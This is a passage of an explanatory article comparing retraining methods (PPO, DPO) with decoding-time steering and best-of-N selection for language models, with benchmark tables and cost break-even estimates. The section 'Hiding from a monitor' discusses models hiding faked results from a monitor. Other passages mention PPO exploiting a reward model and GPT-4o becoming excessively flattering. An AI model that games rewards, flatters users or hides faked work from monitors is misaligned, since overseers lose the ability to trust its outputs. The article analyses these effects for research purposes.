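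Even at equal divergence, blockwise selection takes more computation than a retrained model, because it generates several candidates for every block while the retrained model generates one answer. Mudgal and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the DPO model also generated several answers and the program kept the longest. With 4, 8 or 16 candidates for each method, blockwise selection still had the better trade-off, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. However, length is an easy goal because it requires no judgment of quality.

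Retraining and steering also worked well together. The scorer could steer the DPO model block by block, even though it had not been trained on text from that model. With eight candidates, the combination had a divergence of about 5 nats, half from DPO and half from steering. Steering the original model to a similar result took 32 candidates, or four times as much generated text. With only four candidates, ordinary best-of-N improved the DPO model as much as blockwise selection did.

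The scorer also worked with larger PaLM 2 models without further training. PPO, DPO and IPO make their improvements in a model's weights, so a new base model would have to be retrained.

Han and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 with Llama-2 7B and a value function of the same size. GPT-4 rated the steered chat answers above PPO's in 67% of comparisons. Against DPO, the figure is 65% in the paper's chart but 55% in its text. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, the starting model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and steering 4.29. The result against PPO is weak evidence, because PPO was unstable on this dataset even after the researchers tried three implementations and more than 20 settings.

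The summarization test shows that a higher reward doesn't guarantee better summaries. When the goal was conciseness, PPO reached a higher reward than steering, but GPT-4 preferred the steered summaries in 56% of comparisons. PPO had apparently learned to exploit the reward model.

### Steered base models against released chat models

The developers of Qwen3 and Llama 3 publish base models and "instruct" versions retrained to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues tested how close a base model could come to its instruct version with sparse steering, which applies the score only where the model is uncertain. They trained each value function on about 117,000 answers, which took a few hours on one graphics card.

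With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the Qwen3 base models matched or exceeded their instruct versions on most tests of harmful requests, general instructions and common misconceptions. The Llama base models still scored lower than their instruct versions on general instructions and misconceptions. The table shows three of the models, scored by a reward model and by GPT-4o (from 1 to 10).

| Model and test | Reward: instruct | Reward: steered base | GPT-4o: instruct | GPT-4o: steered base |
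|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 7.52 | 12.66 | 5.61 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 4.20 | 6.20 | 6.95 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 17.92 | 15.45 | 8.84 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 10.06 | 11.07 | 7.62 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 4.14 | 0.95 | 9.04 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 11.06 | 1.37 | 7.37 | 6.25 |

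The two judges disagree about which version of Qwen3-4B handles harmful requests better. Hu and colleagues write that the steered Llama models matched their instruct versions on safety, but GPT-4o scored the steered 3-billion-parameter model almost four points below its instruct version.

The difference between the families probably comes from the base models. When asked how to wrap a present neatly, the Qwen3-4B base model gave numbered steps, while the Llama-3.2-3B base model compared the task to a problem in calculus. Llama's base models also repeated themselves more and often copied the question. When asked for help with hacking a company, the Qwen3-4B base model refused and introduced itself as "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". Alibaba makes Qwen, not OpenAI, so its pretraining evidently included text written by chatbots. Steering Qwen therefore probably started from a model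 that had already learned much of what the instruct version is trained to do.

All the models in this study had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. The program stopped every answer at 256 tokens, which ruled out long reasoning and may have hurt instruct models that write at length. GPT-4o had instructions to ignore cut-off endings, but the reward model had no such instructions.

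Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, steered five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method, energy-based decoding, revises complete answers using a small reward model:

1. The frozen model writes four answers, and the program starts from the one with the highest reward.
2. The program cuts the current answer at a random point, and the frozen model rewrites everything after the cut.
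3. If the reward rises, the program keeps the new version. If it falls by $d$ standard deviations, the program keeps the new version with probability $e^{-3.5d}$.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried 12 revisions.

A revision that lowers the reward by half a standard deviation has a 17% chance of acceptance. Accepting some worse versions keeps the method from simply maximizing the reward. With enough revisions, it would sample from the ideal policy $\pi^*$. The acceptance rule doesn't need the frozen model's probabilities, which cancel because the new endings come from that model.

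| Base model | AlpacaEval 2.0: unsteered | Steered | MATH-500: unsteered | Steered | Seconds per open-ended task: unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 15 | 540 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 7.2 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 24 | 654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 21.0 | 55.8% | 72.0% | 9 | 205 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 14.6 | 28.2 | 36.6% | 70.4% | 29 | 902 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 44.5 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 21 | 415 |

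MATH-500 questions have right answers, so the gains there don't depend on an automated judge's ratings, as they do on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues report that steered models closed much of the gap with their retrained versions and occasionally matched or exceeded them. Steering also made the set of questions each model got right more similar to that of its retrained version. Across five pairs of models, the average correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.39, so large differences remained.

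The study does not establish how much the revisions themselves contribute. Its main comparison includes an unsteered model and an older sampling method, but not best-of-N with the same reward model and similar computation.

### When retraining pays for itself

A developer pays for retraining once, while steering adds a cost to every answer. If training takes $T$ GPU-hours and steering adds $c$ GPU-seconds per answer, the costs are equal after

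$$n = \frac{3600\,T}{c}$$

answers. Zhu, Xie and colleagues, in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, give a figure of at least 70,000 GPU-hours for repeating the reinforcement learning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose steering adds 7 GPU-seconds per answer. The break-even point is then 36 million answers. A service that writes 100,000 answers a day would take about a year to reach it, and one that writes 100 million would take less than nine hours.

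The 7 seconds are an assumption, but a plausible one for a small scorer. By Han and colleagues' formula, scoring $k$ candidates per token adds $k$ times the scorer's computation per token. If a 1-billion-parameter scorer rates 20 candidates for every token of a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra computation is about 2.9 times that of ordinary writing. An answer that normally takes 2.4 GPU-seconds would then need about 7 more.

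The computing time needed in practice varies widely. DeepScaleR, another reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 3,800 GPU-hours to train. Energy-based decoding with Qwen3-8B added 394 seconds per open-ended task on a graphics card that handled one question at a time.

| Training, GPU-hours | Steering, extra GPU-seconds per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 7 | 36 million answers |
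| 3,800 | 7 | 2 million answers |
| 100 (a hypothetical small run) | 7 | 51,000 answers |
| 70,000 | 394 | 640,000 answers |
| 3,800 | 394 | 35,000 answers |

The figures in the last two rows are rough because they combine training and steering costs from models of different sizes. Commercial servers also process many requests at once, which would lower the cost of steering.

Other factors can shift the break-even point in either direction. Training a value function also takes compute, though a few GPU-hours hardly matter next to the thousands needed for retraining. If retraining makes answers shorter, it saves computation on each one. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DeepScaleR averaged 8,520 tokens, compared with 12,602 for the model it started from. But the developer must retrain whenever the goal or the base model changes. A company that retrains four times in a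 year needs four times as many answers to break even as one that retrains once.

Besides requiring more computation, steering can make the user wait longer. With energy-based decoding, an open-ended answer from Qwen3-8B took almost seven minutes instead of 21 seconds.

### Limits of steering

Steering can improve how a frozen model presents its answers, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. Energy-based decoding raised the share of Llama-3-8B's MATH-500 answers with a result in the required format from 3.2% to 28.5%, but only 4.2% were right.

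A little training made steering much more useful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples of math, programming and other tasks. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH-500.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 4.6% | 15.0% |

Fine-tuning and steering together gained far more than the sum of their separate gains, although the accuracy was still low.

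In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same limit, because its optimal policy is the same $\pi^*$. In practice, developers who retrain can also train on examples written by people or a stronger model, and these can contain new knowledge.

Steering also needs access to the frozen model's samples or token probabilities, which a company that sells the model can restrict.

Whoever runs the weights can switch steering off. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, users can't remove the scorer. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the frozen model without the scorer and lose any safety that depended on it. Retrained behavior stays with the weights when people copy them, but further training or a hostile steering score can undo much of it.

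### Limits of retraining

Retraining fixes one trade-off between goals, while steering allows the weights of the scores to change between answers. Training for several goals can also be unstable. Han and colleagues used PPO to train a model to write accurate, complete and concise summaries. During training, the model switched back and forth between the goals, and the final version did badly on one of them. Steering with the sum of three separate value functions improved all three qualities.

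Training for one quality can also change other behavior. In Han and colleagues' tests, DPO on chat data reduced a model's ability to answer medical questions more than steering did. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering in April 2025, as a warning about how developers balance rewards.

Like retraining, steering changes other behavior if it is strong enough, and the frozen model's other skills are safe only while the scorer is off. But a developer can undo a bad steering setting immediately, whereas undoing retraining requires a saved copy of the old weights.

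### Hiding from a monitor

Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for. Does selection avoid this?

Suppose 5% of a frozen model's answers contain faked results that a monitor can detect, and another 1% contain faked results that it can't. Discarding every flagged answer raises the share of hidden fakes only slightly, from 1% to about 1.05% (1 in 95). The model's weights don't change, so its next answer is no more likely to contain a hidden fake. In reinforcement learning, each hidden fake that earns a high reward makes similar ones more likely, so their share can keep growing.

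Selection therefore doesn't teach the model to hide fakes from the monitor, but it can still favor fakes that the monitor misses. If these score higher than honest answers, best-of-N will pick them too often, as it does any overrated answer. A frozen model can also adapt within a conversation if it reads why the monitor rejected its last attempt. If developers later train the model on the selected answers, any fakes among them become training examples.

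### Training a model for selection

Standard retraining improves a model's average answer, while best-of-N returns the best of several answers, and these goals can conflict. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.6 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first has the better average, but the best of eight answers from the second earns 1 − 1/256, or about 0.996, on average. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, note that training for reward tends to make a model's answers more alike, which gives best-of-N less variety to choose from.

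Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, change the training to suit the selection method. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^N$, as in best-of-N. In fine-tuning on example answers, Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply each training update by

$$w = \frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1 - (1-p)^N}$$

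This weight is the percentage by which the chance of success rises when $p$ rises by 1%. It is larger for harder problems, so training concentrates on them. With 16 attempts, a problem the model solves 1% of the time has a weight of 0.93. One it solves half the time has a weight of 0.0002, because 16 attempts will almost certainly include a success.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on competition math problems, using ordinary training for one version and training designed for 64 attempts for another.

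| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| For 64 attempts | 13.5% | 67.6% |

This test counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect way of picking the right one. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested their best-of-N version only on a model that designs proteins. In one experiment, training for best-of-4 lowered the average reward of a single design from 7.26 to 5.82 but raised the expected reward of the best of four from 8.02 to 9.05.

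Training for best-of-N can be expensive, because the obvious method draws as many answers per prompt in training as the program will draw in use. Li and colleagues draw fewer and estimate the rest. They assume that the highest rewards follow the upper end of a bell curve, so that the expected reward of the best of $N$ answers is approximately

$$\mu_{\text{top}} + c_N\, \sigma_{\text{top}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{top}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{top}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a fixed top share of the answers, and $c_N$ grows slowly with $N$. They report better best-of-N results than with GRPO on instruction-following tasks. The approach relies heavily on the highest scores, where overrated answers are concentrated, so errors in the reward model could do more damage than in ordinary training.

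Selection can also serve several goals with one model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with answers that are numbers $y$ between 0 and 1. One user's reward is $1 - y^2$, which is highest at 0, and another's is $1 - (1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. Ordinary training on the average reward produces a model that always answers 0.5. Each user then gets a reward of 0.75, and drawing more answers doesn't help because they are all the same.

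If each user will choose the better of two answers, the best model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. A single answer is worth 0.67 on average, but the better of two is worth 0.83 to either user. With more candidates, the best model's answers shift toward 0 and 1. A model trained for this kind of selection is worse for anyone who uses it without choosing among several answers.

### Training a model to imitate steered output

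Developers can also use steering to produce better outputs, then train the model to produce similar ones in a single pass. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe an earlier method of this kind, BoNBoN, which trains a model to write single answers that resemble the output of best-of-N. The developer runs the search during training instead of for every answer.

Zhu and colleagues build on decoding-time realignment, a method from Liu, Guo and colleagues that mixes an untuned and a tuned model with adjustable strength. Setting the strength to 2 exaggerates the effect of tuning. On Arena-Hard, where an automated judge evaluates responses to difficult user requests, this setting beat the DPO models themselves in three of four cases.

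| Base model | Before DPO | DPO | Mixture at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 45.5% | 58.0% |

DPO with a weaker penalty might have reached similar scores, so the table doesn't prove that steering has a higher ceiling.

To avoid running two models for every answer, Zhu and colleagues train one model $\pi_\theta$ to match the mixture at every token:

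$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mix}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixture at strength $\alpha$.

The untuned model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and the tuned one was DeepScaleR, which reasons more briefly. Training took 200 steps of 16 examples each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 80.2% | |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 85.2% | 34% |
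| Imitating the mixture, α = 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Imitating the mixture, α = 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Second round, α = 2 | 29.2% | 81.4% | 55% |
| Third round, α = 2 | 14.6% | 75.9% | 60% |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, the new model did about as well as DeepScaleR. The lead on AIME was about one problem out of 30. The second round more than halved the reasoning's length with little change in accuracy from the original model, but the third shortened it too much. The short training run depended on DeepScaleR, whose training had taken 3,800 GPU-hours.

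The imitating model has a fixed strength, so Zhu and colleagues also built an adjustable version. They add one small trainable layer at the bottom of the model and mix the outputs with and without it. At a strength of 1, this matched full DPO, and users could change the strength after training. But with Qwen2.5-7B, a strength of 2 raised the score for first replies in a conversation from 7.43 before DPO to 8.51, while lowering the score for second replies from 7.01 to 5.58.

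### Use in deployed systems

The public record on deployment is much clearer for retraining than for steering. Developers such as Meta and Alibaba release retrained chat versions of their models and publish reports on the training. The record for steering consists mostly of general, conflicting statements by researchers. Han and colleagues wrote in 2024 that best-of-N and other search methods were too expensive for real-world use. Two years later, Li and colleagues described models as "increasingly deployed" with a program that samples several answers and returns the best. Takakura and colleagues went further, writing that people rarely use an aligned model without some such method. Neither statement names a product.

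Some experiments have come close to commercial conditions. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary service. Zhu and colleagues built their adjustable layer into vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, where it lowered the number of answers per second. It is hard for outsiders to establish how often companies select among several answers in their own products, because users see only the chosen one.
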